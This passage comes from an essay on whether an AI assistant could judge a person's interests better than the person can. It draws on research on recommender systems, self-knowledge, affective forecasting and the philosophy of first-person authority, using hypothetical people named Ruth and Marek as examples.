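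Long-run retention measures whether people come back, a decision the far-sighted self may already control. In the table, Ruth gains 1 per session from the feed with a moreishness of 0.9. Someone whose time is worth 1.2 per item instead of 1 would lose 1.8 and stay away. So if the remaining users have longer sessions but there are fewer of them, the feed is probably getting worse for people. But returning isn't always a considered choice. People return out of habit or because their friends are there, and in the flattery experiment they were keener to return to the chatbot that flattered them. A platform might even keep people by changing what they want.

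*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) tries to combine choices and ratings. It gives each item two scores for each person: enrichment, which is its real value to them, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but the paper assumes that enrichment counts for more in ratings. Suppose that, for Ruth, a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a dating show scores 3 and 9. If enrichment has a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6 when she chooses, the show gets 6.6 and the documentary 4.4, so she picks the show. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 when she rates them afterwards, the documentary gets 6.8 and the show 4.2. A system that knew the weights could work back to the original scores. The assumption seems reasonable for films, but less so for advice. The people who had just talked to a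 flattering chatbot rated it highly, perhaps because it was pleasant to hear that they were right.

The most direct method is to let people say what they are trying to achieve. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) propose recommenders that work from goals people state in ordinary language, and that keep a description of those goals which users can inspect and correct. Ruth could write that she wants to keep up with the news without getting angry before a shift. If she can only communicate through her behaviour, she has to turn down things that tempt her until the algorithm adapts. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) models this strategy and finds that it is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Even a small deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show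 strong disinterest, makes the strategy much easier.

### Which self is right?

These methods mostly treat what people want on reflection as what they really want, which is an assumption the researchers chose, not something they found in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they side with the far-sighted self. *The Inversion Problem* goes further and concedes in a footnote that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

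The same paper also notes that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations, where people have had plenty of practice. Ruth has spent years on wards, so if she felt uneasy during her afternoon with the hospital team, her unease might be better evidence about the job than the careful list of pros and cons she wrote afterwards.

People's considered answers have biases of their own. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person had said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person, so a larger selection might have given a different result. Even so, these users' stated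 preferences were probably not just their better judgment with the impulses removed. Reflection seemed to let them avoid their opponents, whereas on Facebook it seemed to make people more open to other groups.

A stated wish can also be an aspiration. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, one of the researchers recalls joining a service that posted films to its customers, ordering *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returning it unwatched four months later. The paper uses the story to show that recommending worthwhile things isn't enough, because people may never get round to them. The researcher eventually watched the film on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. It would therefore have been a mistake, or at least too hasty, to conclude from the return that the researcher didn't really want to watch it and only liked the idea of being someone who would.

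A system that combined all these signals might work out very accurately what Ruth wants when she has time to think. It could learn to ignore her late-night scrolling and her weakness for compliments. But her survey answers, careful choices and regrets all come from her, so they can reflect her mistakes. If she sincerely wants the hospital job because she is wrong about how running a ward will feel, the system could solve the inversion problem perfectly and still recommend the wrong job.

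## How well do people know their own feelings and future happiness?

Ruth could be right about how she feels today but wrong about why she wants the ward job, how well she would run a ward, or how she will feel after a year of it. Psychologists have tested these kinds of self-knowledge separately, and people are much better at some than at others. The results give a rough idea of how accurate an AI system would have to be to know these things better than the person does.

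### Why people choose what they choose

The classic evidence that people misjudge their own reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked to explain their choice, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone denied it.

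Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In their view, someone explaining their own choice looks for a plausible cause, roughly as an observer would. If Ruth says she wants the ward job for the money, she may just be giving the reason people usually have for wanting a promotion. That reason may be correct, but a stranger could have guessed it too.

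*Telling More Than We Can Know* became famous without settling the question. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call it perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but add that no research programme was continuing its work. Critics complained that it never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and when they reanalysed a related experiment, they found clear evidence that people did have some access to their reasons. Other psychologists argued that people who think aloud during a task can report things they would have to reconstruct afterwards.

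The researchers in the shop also had an advantage unrelated to introspection, because they could compare dozens of choices while each shopper knew only her own. An AI system with records of many people's choices has the same advantage, and might notice that nurses tend to apply for promotion soon after a friend gets one. But it can't learn much about any one person from a pattern like this. Even if position had made no difference, about a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the rightmost pair, and the researchers couldn't tell which shoppers those were. Ruth could also be right that the hospital job would be good for her even if she is wrong about why she wants it.

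### What people are like

The psychologist Simine Vazire wanted to know when other people judge someone's personality better than that person does, so she couldn't use self-reports as the standard, the way the Facebook study did. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010), 165 participants rated their own personalities, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them too. The participants then took a set of behavioural tests, and Vazire checked whose ratings best matched the results.

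Simine Vazire's self–other knowledge asymmetry model predicts that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety, because they have more information. Other people should be better judges of traits that a person badly wants to have, such as intelligence, because they have less at stake than that person does. The results of her test fitted the model. People were the best judges of their own neuroticism, their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, and everyone was about equally good at judging extraversion.

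In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explains that people's ratings of themselves on traits like intelligence and beauty had almost no relationship to reality, because some people rated themselves too high and others too low. An AI system therefore couldn't correct these ratings just by lowering them all a little. Close friends and relatives often gave even more flattering ratings, but they gave the highest ones to the people who really were smarter or better looking.

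In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, an earlier and more natural test, Vazire and Mehl compared both people's own ratings of their daily behaviour and ratings by those close to them with unobtrusive recordings of what they did over four days. On average, the two sets of ratings were about equally accurate, and each often contained information that the other lacked. In a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, Vazire concludes more generally that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

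Ruth's case involves both kinds of trait. If she says she lies awake worrying before a difficult shift, her sister and her assistant should probably believe her. But her old colleagues may be better judges than she is of whether she leads a team well, because others can see how she leads and she cares a lot about the answer. On that question, her assistant might learn more from their replies to her messages than from the messages she writes.

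### How people feel now

People report their feelings most accurately when they describe how they feel at the moment. *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, part of a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, concludes from the research that people have better insight into their own emotional experience than anyone else does.

The evidence for this is less independent than it looks, because people usually find out whether someone is happy by asking them. Vazire's anxiety tests were an exception, but they measured how anxiously people behaved, which isn't quite the same as how anxious they felt. It would take strong evidence to show that Ruth is wrong when she says she is miserable tonight, and current models don't come close to providing it. Even models that read people's daily diaries could tell only roughly whether someone was having a worse day than usual.

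### Life after tenure

A decision about a job depends more on future feelings than on present ones. Psychologists use the term "affective forecast" for a prediction of how a future event will make someone feel. According to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, but they make mistakes about how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

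The best-known example is *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998). The researchers asked assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to rate, from 1 to 7, how happy they would be in the years after getting tenure (a permanent post) and in the years after being turned down. They also asked former assistant professors, whose tenure had already been decided, to rate how happy they were on the same scale.

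| | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Up to five years after getting tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Up to five years after being refused | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Six to ten years after getting tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Six to ten years after being refused | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. Among those who had been through it, the difference was only about 0.5 points, small enough to be due to chance.

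However, only 20 people who had been refused tenure replied, and only seven of them had received the decision in the previous five years, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of a point or more. It also compared one group's predictions with a different group's happiness, so it can't show how wrong any individual was.

A larger study of students in the same paper had a similar result for bad events. Students who had never been through a breakup expected to rate their happiness at 3.89 out of 7 two months after one. Those who had been through one in the previous two months rated theirs at 5.42, slightly higher than the first group's current rating of 5.27. Some of them may have ended the relationship themselves, which would make a breakup easier to bear. Predictions about good events were much more accurate. Single students expected to rate their happiness at 5.79 six months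 into a relationship, and students in relationships rated theirs at 5.91 if they had been together for six months or less and 5.71 if it had been longer.

### Why people expect bad feelings to last

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible reasons why people overestimate how long their feelings will last. People may imagine the wrong event, for example, or rely on false theories about what makes people happy. They may also exaggerate on purpose, as when a student gets herself to stay in and study by telling herself that failing algebra would ruin her life.

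Another of the six is focalism. Someone who imagines an event tends to forget what else will be going on at the time. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine their team winning and forget about their deadlines at work. When Ruth imagines running the ward, she probably doesn't picture herself still waiting for a bus in the rain.

The paper's main explanation is immune neglect. People have many ways of making bad news easier to live with, such as finding reasons to think they never really wanted what they lost. Gilbert and colleagues call these defences a psychological immune system. They work best when people don't notice them, so people leave them out of their forecasts. Because the defences act only on bad feelings, immune neglect would also help explain why students were wrong about breakups but right about new relationships.

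If this is correct, people should be especially bad at predicting which disappointments they will recover from quickly. If one careless interviewer turns Ruth down for the ward job, she can tell herself that he hadn't read her application. A rejection from a panel of six nurses who know her work is harder to explain away. In their later experiments, Gilbert and colleagues found that people expected bad feelings to last equally long whether or not the situation made such defences easy to use.

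Overestimating feelings doesn't always lead to a bad choice. Suppose Ruth expects a happiness of 8 out of 10 at the hospital and 6 at the clinic, but the real figures would be 6.5 and 5.5. She exaggerates the difference but is right about which job she would enjoy more. The error matters when she weighs that difference against something else. Suppose the clinic's regular hours are worth another 1.5 points to her, which she judges correctly because she has worked regular hours before. The hospital then scores higher on her forecasts, by 8 to 7.5, but the clinic scores higher on the real figures, by 7 to 6.5.

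### Did people misunderstand the question?

Some of the apparent error may come from how researchers ask. In a typical study, they tell people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time later. After the event, they ask people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people take the first question to be about the event. If so, people predict how happy they will feel about the event but later report how happy they are overall.

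In one study, 394 students who supported Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election predicted, three weeks before the vote, how happy they would feel if Obama won. McCain's supporters expected to feel bad, at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 9. A few days after Obama's victory, those asked about their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations. But those asked how happy they were that Obama had won felt almost exactly as bad as they had expected.

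A follow-up with other students supported the explanation. The researchers asked them how happy they would feel in general after their candidate won, then asked what they had taken the question to mean. Depending on how the options were worded, 75% or 81% said they had thought it was about the election.

In an experiment with exam grades, most students got a lower grade than they expected. Those asked the usual question had predicted that their general happiness after a disappointing grade would be 4.4 out of 9, but they later reported 6.4. Other students first answered a question about how they would feel about the grade itself, which made it clear that the next question was about their general happiness. They predicted 5.4 and reported 6.0, so clarifying the question removed about two-thirds of the error.

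Levine and colleagues combined the results of 84 studies covering 9,870 participants. When researchers waited before asking about happiness in general, people had overestimated their feelings by an average of 0.80 standard deviations. When researchers asked immediately after the event, or asked specifically about it, the average error was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Wilson and Gilbert disputed this analysis in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They argued that it left out studies that contradicted its claims, misclassified others and combined conditions designed to have opposite effects. For studies that asked about feelings towards the event immediately after it, the original analysis had found an average error of almost exactly zero. Wilson and Gilbert recalculated it as 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

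In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied that the overall pattern survived these changes. They also added an experiment on timing. Some people read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their predictions averaged 4.9 out of 9. Others read the article and reported an average of 4.3 when asked immediately, but 2.9 when asked after watching a neutral video for two minutes.

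Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. This is the more important error for Ruth's decision, because she will spend most of her working days thinking about patients and rotas, and very few thinking about having got the job. She may also misunderstand the question in the same way when she asks herself whether the ward job would make her happy. If she answers by imagining how proud of it she would feel, she has predicted her feelings about the job, when her general happiness is what matters for the next five years.

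### Right on average, wrong about individuals

People's predictions of their feelings can be right on average but inaccurate for individuals. In the exam experiment, students predicted their feelings about the grade itself with no overall bias, but their predictions correlated only weakly (0.31) with their later feelings. This was partly because "lower than expected" covered everything from a slight disappointment to a failed exam.

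The election study produced a correlation of 0.89 when the question was about Obama's victory. But the study included supporters of both candidates, so anyone who knew which candidate each student supported could have predicted much of the difference between them. When the question was about happiness in general, the correlation was 0.30.

That lower figure is typical. Levine and colleagues cite an analysis of 16 studies in which the average correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.28. At that correlation, someone who predicts above-average happiness has about a 59% chance of being happier than average, compared with 50% from guessing. The average combines different events and questions, so the accuracy an AI would have to beat varies. Still, it suggests that an AI could beat people more easily at forecasting their feelings than at reporting their current opinions, which stay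 fairly consistent over two weeks.

### Asking a stranger

Gilbert and his colleagues found a simple way to improve these forecasts. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with a male student. Beforehand, each woman predicted, on a scale from 1 to 100, how much she would enjoy it. Some based their predictions on the man's photograph and a profile listing things like his age, height, and favourite film and book. The others saw only another woman's rating of how much she had enjoyed a speed date with the same man.

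The women predicted their enjoyment of the dates more accurately from the stranger's rating than from the profile, with errors 49% smaller. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* explains that every woman had seen both kinds of information by the time of her date, so the groups went in with the same information. Yet when the researchers asked which kind would help them predict their enjoyment of a date with a different man, 84% chose the photograph and profile.

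In a second experiment, students wrote a story and learned that another student would use it to classify their personality as one of three types, one of them clearly unflattering. Before predicting how they would feel if they got the unflattering type, some students read descriptions of all three types, while others saw only how a previous student had felt after getting it. The second group's prediction errors were 63% smaller.

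Another person's report of an experience helps people predict their own feelings because it reflects parts of the experience that they fail to imagine. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes an experiment in which people received a prize and then had to do a tedious task. People who knew what the prize was predicted their feelings badly, apparently because they imagined the prize and neglected the task. People who knew only how a previous participant had felt predicted their own feelings accurately.

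The experiment covered in Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) compared two sources of information a woman could use to predict how much she would enjoy a date. In both groups, the woman going on the date made the prediction herself, and the stranger knew nothing about her. The experiment therefore didn't test whether someone else could judge her future happiness better than she could. The article's headline, that other people know more about our happiness than we do, overstates the result.

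### A million strangers

An AI system could apply the same method using reports from thousands of nurses who took jobs like Ruth's, rather than one woman's rating. Some of the reports might come from a week into the job and others from five years in. The system could give more weight to nurses who resemble Ruth, as film recommendation systems do with viewers who have similar tastes.

Ruth could read those reports too, but people don't make full use of them, so the assistant may still have an advantage. Walsh and Ayton asked 591 people to imagine having a chronic illness and to predict their happiness a year later. Some read that ten patients with the illness had an average happiness of 6.5 out of 9, some read a description of kidney disease and its treatment, and others read both. Those who saw only the description predicted the least happiness, and those who saw both predicted more. Those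 who saw only the patients' rating predicted the most, but even they expected to be less happy than the patients were.

Nobody in the study developed kidney disease, so the researchers had to assume that the patients' average was the right answer. An individual may have good reason to expect something different. But if people generally give other people's experiences too little weight, an assistant could, through better judgement, make better forecasts than Ruth from the same reports.

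People also seem to overrate the value of having something in common with the person they ask. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Predicting what we will like* that a stranger's reaction can be as good a guide as a friend's. Gilbert predicts in Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) that if two random people ranked all human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99%.

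That may be true when the options range from a good meal to a broken leg, but people mostly need help choosing between much more similar options. As the Jester data showed, a random person's preference is almost no guide to someone else's, even for jokes. Ruth needs to know which of two decent jobs would suit her, and nurses may disagree about that.

The women in the speed-dating study were also students predicting how much they would enjoy a date lasting a few minutes. Gilbert admitted to Time that, for marriage, the only really helpful adviser would be someone who had already been married to the same person. He added that his first wife couldn't predict much about his second wife's experience, because he had changed.

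Jobs raise a further problem because nurses choose them, whereas the researchers decided which women met which men. If nurses at small clinics are happier than those who run hospital wards, it may be because people who like a quiet life apply to clinics. Someone who enjoys emergencies could soon be bored there. More reports would make the average more precise but wouldn't solve this problem unless they also included enough about each nurse to show who was similar to Ruth before taking the job.

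The person most similar to Ruth is Ruth herself a few years ago. Walsh and Ayton note that people remember their past feelings inaccurately and tend to recall unusual occasions, so her memories of leading a team may be a poor guide. Her old messages are a better one because she wrote them at the time. They are still a biased sample, because she wrote to her sister at midnight when the rotas went wrong and probably didn't write when they went well.

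## Does a person's authority about their own mind extend to their interests?

If Ruth says that her back hurts, her sister would need an extraordinary reason to reply, "No, it doesn't." Philosophers call this special standing of people's statements about their own minds first-person authority. Suppose Ruth also says "I want to leave my job" and, about a job the hospital has offered her, "This job is good for me". The main accounts of first-person authority support her statements about her pain and about what she wants for different reasons, but they give very little support to her statement that the job is good for her.

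### Looking inward

The traditional explanation is that people can observe their own minds in a way nobody else can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) distinguishes two versions. On the acquaintance view, Ruth is directly aware of her pain. If she infers from a wet pavement that it rained last night, she could be wrong because someone had hosed it down. She doesn't have to infer her pain from something else, since on many philosophers' view a pain and how it feels are the same thing.

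On the inner sense view, the mind has a mechanism that detects its own states, roughly as eyes detect objects. The philosopher David Armstrong, who held this view, accepted that the mechanism could in principle be linked to somebody else's mind. If he was right, Ruth has privileged access to her mind only because of how the mechanism is connected, and a good enough device could have the same access.

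Both versions fit "I'm in pain" best. They fit "I want to leave my job" less well, because wanting something is partly a disposition to act and feel in certain ways, such as reading job adverts or feeling relieved at the thought of giving notice, and Ruth can't observe a disposition just by looking inward. "This job is good for me" doesn't describe anything inside her. Introspection may show her how excited she is about the ward and how convinced she is that it would suit her, but not whether it would.

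Few philosophers now think people are infallible even about their own minds. The encyclopedia gives the example of Kate, who trusts her therapist and believes him when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. He is mistaken, so by deferring to an expert, Kate has formed a false belief about her own attitude. A trusted AI assistant could give Ruth a false belief in the same way, and her self-reports would then repeat its mistake.

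### Knowing what one means

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that appealing to an inner view didn't explain people's authority about their own minds, because it left open why they should see their own minds any better than other people's. He looked for the explanation in how people understand each other's speech.

Suppose Ruth says, "The rota is unfair," and both she and her sister know that she sincerely takes the sentence to be true and knows what she means by it. Then Ruth knows what she believes. Her sister may not, because she has to work out what Ruth means by "unfair" and could get it wrong. Ruth doesn't have to interpret herself this way. She may occasionally misuse a word, but if her words didn't generally mean what she intended, nobody could understand her. Anyone who treats her as a speaker therefore has to presume that she usually knows what she means, and so what she believes.

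Davidson set pain aside and applied this argument to attitudes such as beliefs and desires. It supports Ruth's authority about "I want to leave my job" and about part of her third statement. If she sincerely says that the hospital job is good for her, she almost certainly believes it, but she has no special authority about whether the belief is true. Similarly, in one of Davidson's examples, someone who claims to have noticed that a house is on fire has special authority about whether he believes there is a fire, but none about whether there is one.

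### Looking outward

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, observed that people often learn what they believe without looking inward. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts about the world as you would if they asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because people look through the belief to what it is about.

Alex Byrne has turned this observation into a rule of inference: from *p*, conclude "I believe that *p*". Anyone who reasons from a premise already believes it, so the conclusion is true even when the premise is false. If Ruth reasons "The hospital job is good for me, so I believe that it's good for me", her conclusion will be right even if the job would make her miserable. The rule doesn't work for other people's beliefs, since "It's snowing, so Sam believes that it's snowing" fails if Sam hasn't looked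 outside.

Transparency shows why authority about a belief doesn't extend to what the belief is about. To find out whether she thinks the job is good for her, Ruth considers the pay, the staff and the rota. Her assistant can examine these too, and may know more about them than she does.

The method works better for beliefs than for desires. Byrne extends it to all mental states, but if Ruth tried to discover whether she wants to leave by asking whether leaving would be a good idea, she could easily get the wrong answer. In *What Do You Really Want?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Quassim Cassam describes someone who wants a gin and tonic even though their doctor has told them to drink less, which gives them a good reason not to want one.

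Another objection is that the method may create a belief instead of revealing one. If Ruth has never wondered whether the clinic is well run, thinking about it may give her an opinion she didn't have before.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran holds that people who ask about their own minds are often trying to form an attitude. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) distinguishes two kinds of question people ask about their own minds. They answer a theoretical question by discovering something that was already there, and a deliberative question by reaching a decision or commitment.

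When Ruth asks "What do I want?", she may be trying to detect a wish that she has been suppressing for months, or she may be weighing the reasons for leaving to work out what to want. In the second case, if she decides in favor of leaving and all goes well, reaching that conclusion is how she comes to want to leave. Her authority about that desire then comes more from having formed it than from having observed it.

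A person can make up her mind about what to believe by weighing reasons, but she can't stop her back from hurting that way. Weighing reasons can also settle whether she believes "This job is good for me", without making that belief true.

Moran accepts that people sometimes have to learn about their own attitudes from evidence, as an observer would. Suppose Ruth notices that she never returns her father's calls and concludes that she must resent him. Yet when she thinks about him, she finds nothing to resent. She may be sure of her conclusion, but she knows about her resentment in much the way a therapist would. On Moran's view, she is alienated from it, and more evidence of the same kind wouldn't change that.

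### What the sceptics leave standing

Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people make gross errors about their current conscious experience, even when they reflect on it at length in good conditions. His examples include errors about how much of the visual field is clear at any moment and whether all joy has some feeling in common. These are difficult questions about the structure of experience, and someone who answers them badly could still know that her back hurts.

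It would also be hard for a machine to overrule Ruth about her pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman argues that researchers can recognise pain on a brain scan only because they have already matched scans with people's reports of pain. If a scanner indicated that she was comfortable while she said she was in agony, the case for believing the scanner would rest on other people's introspection.

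Peter Carruthers presents a bigger challenge to Ruth's authority about what she wants. He thinks people read their own minds with the same mental system they use to read other people's, and that it evolved for dealing with others. The system takes in sensory experience, including the words people hear in their heads, and interprets it using what they know about their situation. Ruth can recognise a raw sensation such as pain without much interpretation, but she has to interpret herself to know that she wants to leave. Her main advantage is that she has more material to interpret, including the silent remarks she never types. Her assistant lacks those, but it has a better record of what she did type, and on Carruthers's account, she may not be the better interpreter.

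Cassam's criticism is the most directly relevant to interests. He complains that philosophers have concentrated on mundane self-knowledge, such as knowing that you want a gin and tonic, and neglected what he calls substantial self-knowledge, which includes knowing your character, values, complex emotions and deepest desires. Elsewhere he includes knowing that a change of career would make you happy, which is very close to what Ruth needs to know.

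One of his examples comes from the philosopher Krista Lawlor. A woman called Katherine is folding clothes her son has outgrown when she catches herself imagining and remembering certain things. She infers from these that she wants another child. Nobody else can see this evidence, but she could still misread it, perhaps by taking an idle daydream for a longing.

Cassam argues that even knowing you want a gin and tonic takes a very quick inference of this kind. Defenders of direct self-knowledge disagree, but Ruth's authority about her interests doesn't depend on who is right. According to a review of Cassam's *Self-Knowledge for Humans* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, everyone accepts that substantial self-knowledge rests on evidence, much like knowledge of other people's traits and values. So even philosophers who think Ruth knows her passing thoughts in some special way don't claim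 that she knows what kind of person she is in the same way. She has to learn that from her life so far, some of which other people have seen too.

### Three routes from mind to interests

Ruth's authority could still extend to her interests if they were closely enough connected to her mind. Her mental states might determine what is good for her, she might have the best evidence about it, or her decisions might make things good for her.

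The first route works in simple cases. Suppose Ruth's back is keeping her awake and she tries two pillows. If all that matters is which one hurts less now, she is the authority. A physiotherapist who insisted that the other pillow hurt less would have misunderstood the question, because what is good for Ruth here depends only on what she feels at that moment.

The hospital job is different, even if we assume that only feelings matter for wellbeing, which many theories deny. The feelings that count are mostly those she would have on hundreds of future working days, but first-person authority covers her present state of mind. When she says how she will feel in three years, she is forecasting, and people often forecast their feelings poorly.

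The argument still fails if we replace feelings with desires. If Ruth's good depends on her deepest desires, she may have to work out what they are, as Katherine did. The argument succeeds only if Ruth's interests depend on mental states that she knows with authority.

The second route relies on evidence. Besides her afternoon with the ward team, Ruth may have evidence she has never shared. Perhaps she dreads night shifts because of something that happened on one years ago. If the choice depends on facts like these, she will probably judge it better than her assistant.

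But suppose Ruth thinks she is just a bit tired, and a blood test shows that she is severely anaemic. Her doctor then has better evidence than she does about whether starting a demanding job next month would be good for her. Ruth's authority about her interests is like that of a witness who happened to stand nearest an accident. She can lose it when someone else gets better evidence, and she can give much of it away by telling others what she knows.

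Gilbert Ryle, writing in 1949, thought that all self-knowledge was roughly like this, and that people know themselves better than others do mainly because they are always there to observe their own behaviour. That is hard to believe about pain, but it seems about right for interests. On this view, Ruth's advantage is a matter of degree, since an assistant that has read her messages has observed a lot of her behaviour too.

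The third route is that deciding can make something good for a person. Suppose Ruth has one free evening a week and would enjoy a choir or a pottery class about equally. She picks the choir, learns the music and arranges her week around rehearsals. A year later, missing a concert would be a much greater loss to her than missing a pottery class, partly because she chose the choir.

On Victoria McGeer's account, someone who says "I want to go to the beach" commits to acting accordingly, for instance by going when the chance arises. People can therefore predict their own behaviour very well, because they can make their predictions come true.

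This power has limits. Ruth might decide to become someone who thrives on night shifts, tell everyone about it and commit fully to the work. If her body can't adapt, her commitment won't help her sleep, and it may keep her in the wrong job for longer. Commitment could probably make only some parts of the hospital job better for her. It could make the ward's successes matter to her, but it wouldn't fill the ward's vacancies.

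### Predicting a decision and making one

With enough data, the assistant could in principle overcome any advantage Ruth gets from private evidence. Moran's contrast between discovering and deciding is a more serious problem for the assistant, because it seems to show that even perfect predictions would leave something out.

Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that there is a 97% chance she will take the hospital job. If she is still deciding, this doesn't settle whether she should take it. That depends on things like the patients, the pay and the rota. Being likely to take a job isn't normally a reason to take it. If she replied "Then I suppose I'm taking it", she would be treating her own choice as something outside her control.

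Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop but keeps giving in. The gambler ought to be realistic about his record. But if he only uses it to predict whether he will gamble tonight, he avoids a decision that is still his to make. An outsider can make the same prediction without avoiding a decision, because the outsider doesn't have one to make.

If Ruth's commitments also help determine what is good for her, an observer who knows only her habits and traits may treat as fixed something she has yet to settle. On this view, the assistant could have an excellent record of predicting her choices and still not know what is good for her, because part of that depends on a decision she hasn't made.

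The best reply is that an outsider could predict the decision too. Hieronymi (2026) agrees in *Prediction and Decision* that predicting and deciding are different. You might predict that you will lose a match because your opponent is better, or you might decide to lose it because you want to save your strength. Evidence about what is likely supports the prediction, while reasons for acting support the decision, and no amount of evidence adds up to a decision. But Hieronymi argues that decisions can still be predicted. Your best friend can be certain that you will take a job or marry your partner, because she knows what you care about and what you will find convincing.

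Even the person deciding can accept such a prediction. In one of Hieronymi's cases, a friend confidently predicts that someone will adopt a child. The person trusts the friend and believes the prediction, but still hasn't decided, because they don't yet see the reasons as the friend expects them to. As they gradually come to see those reasons, they may only grow more confident that the friend was right, so they don't have to forget the prediction to decide.

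Hieronymi argues that a person can still have something to decide when the outcome is certain, because a certain outcome isn't necessarily beyond their influence. With the adoption, the outcome may be certain, but only because the person will decide in favour. An outcome can also be uncertain and beyond a person's influence, as when a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness whatever they do.

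This reply seems right to me about knowledge. Suppose Ruth's sister knows in March that Ruth will pick the choir, and that Ruth comes to love almost anything she joins. Her sister can know that the choir will be good for Ruth, even though Ruth won't choose it until April and her choice will help make it good. An AI system could in principle know the same thing. Moran has identified something only Ruth can do for herself, but it doesn't follow that some facts about her are ones nobody else can know.

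It matters how the outsider makes the prediction, though. The friend in Hieronymi's example predicts the decision by following the person's reasons. The assistant might instead predict that Ruth will take the hospital job because 97% of nurses with similar records took jobs like it. If the clinic then offers her the chance to train students, her sister may know that this will change her mind, while the assistant may fail to predict it. A system that can predict Ruth's choices without understanding her reasons is also unlikely to be able to tell which choices she would come to care about.

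A correct prediction that someone will decide badly can also bear on their interests. Hieronymi discusses Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reason to write a review but expects to keep putting it off. It would be best for him to accept the invitation and write the review, but if he isn't going to write it, he should decline. Someone who accurately predicts his procrastination therefore knows something important about which answer he should give, and he may be too optimistic to see it himself.

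However, he might be able to change the prediction. Hieronymi suggests that he could raise the stakes with a side bet, and if that would get him to write the review, accepting is best again. Ruth's assistant could wrongly treat her future decisions as fixed. Suppose it recommends the clinic because she has never managed to leave a ward on time. If Ruth successfully arranges for a colleague to send her home at six every evening, the forecast will be wrong and the assistant will lose its main argument for the clinic.

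## Does the answer depend on what wellbeing is?

Ruth's authority about her own mind makes her the best judge of her interests only if those interests depend on the parts of her mind she knows best. Philosophers disagree about whether they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, theories of wellbeing are usually sorted into three families. In the first, what is good for a person depends on how their life feels. In the second, it depends on whether they get what they want. In the third, it depends on a list of things, such as friendship and knowledge, that can be good even for someone who doesn't want them.

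Both of Ruth's jobs are in nursing, so these theories might well agree about them. They disagree more when the choice is between less similar lives. Marek is a 34-year-old jazz pianist who plays two nights a week, teaches children in the afternoons and worries about the rent. An insurance company has offered him a permanent office job, which would limit his playing to weekends. He wants to turn it down. His AI assistant has ten years of his messages, calendars and bank statements, as well as a mood diary from his phone, and it recommends that he take the job.

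### How the hours feel

Hedonism is the theory that wellbeing consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's famous version, the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. To compare Marek's two lives, someone would have to know how the hours in each would feel. Suppose he spends 40 hours a week working or playing, and the pleasantness of each hour can range from −10 to 10.

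| | On stage, at 8 an hour | Other hours | Weekly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pianist | 6 hours | 34 hours of teaching, travel and invoices, at −1 | 48 − 34 = 14 |
| Office worker | 3 hours | 37 hours in the office, at 1 | 24 + 37 = 61 |

Marek could easily get this wrong, because he remembers the concerts and forgets the invoices. The assistant has the mood diary, so it may know better than he does how the last three years felt. But the figure for the office is a forecast. If an hour there were slightly unpleasant, at −0.3 instead of 1, the office week would total about 13 and the pianist's life would be better. People forecast their own feelings poorly, but none of the experiments suggests that an AI can forecast one person's feelings precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

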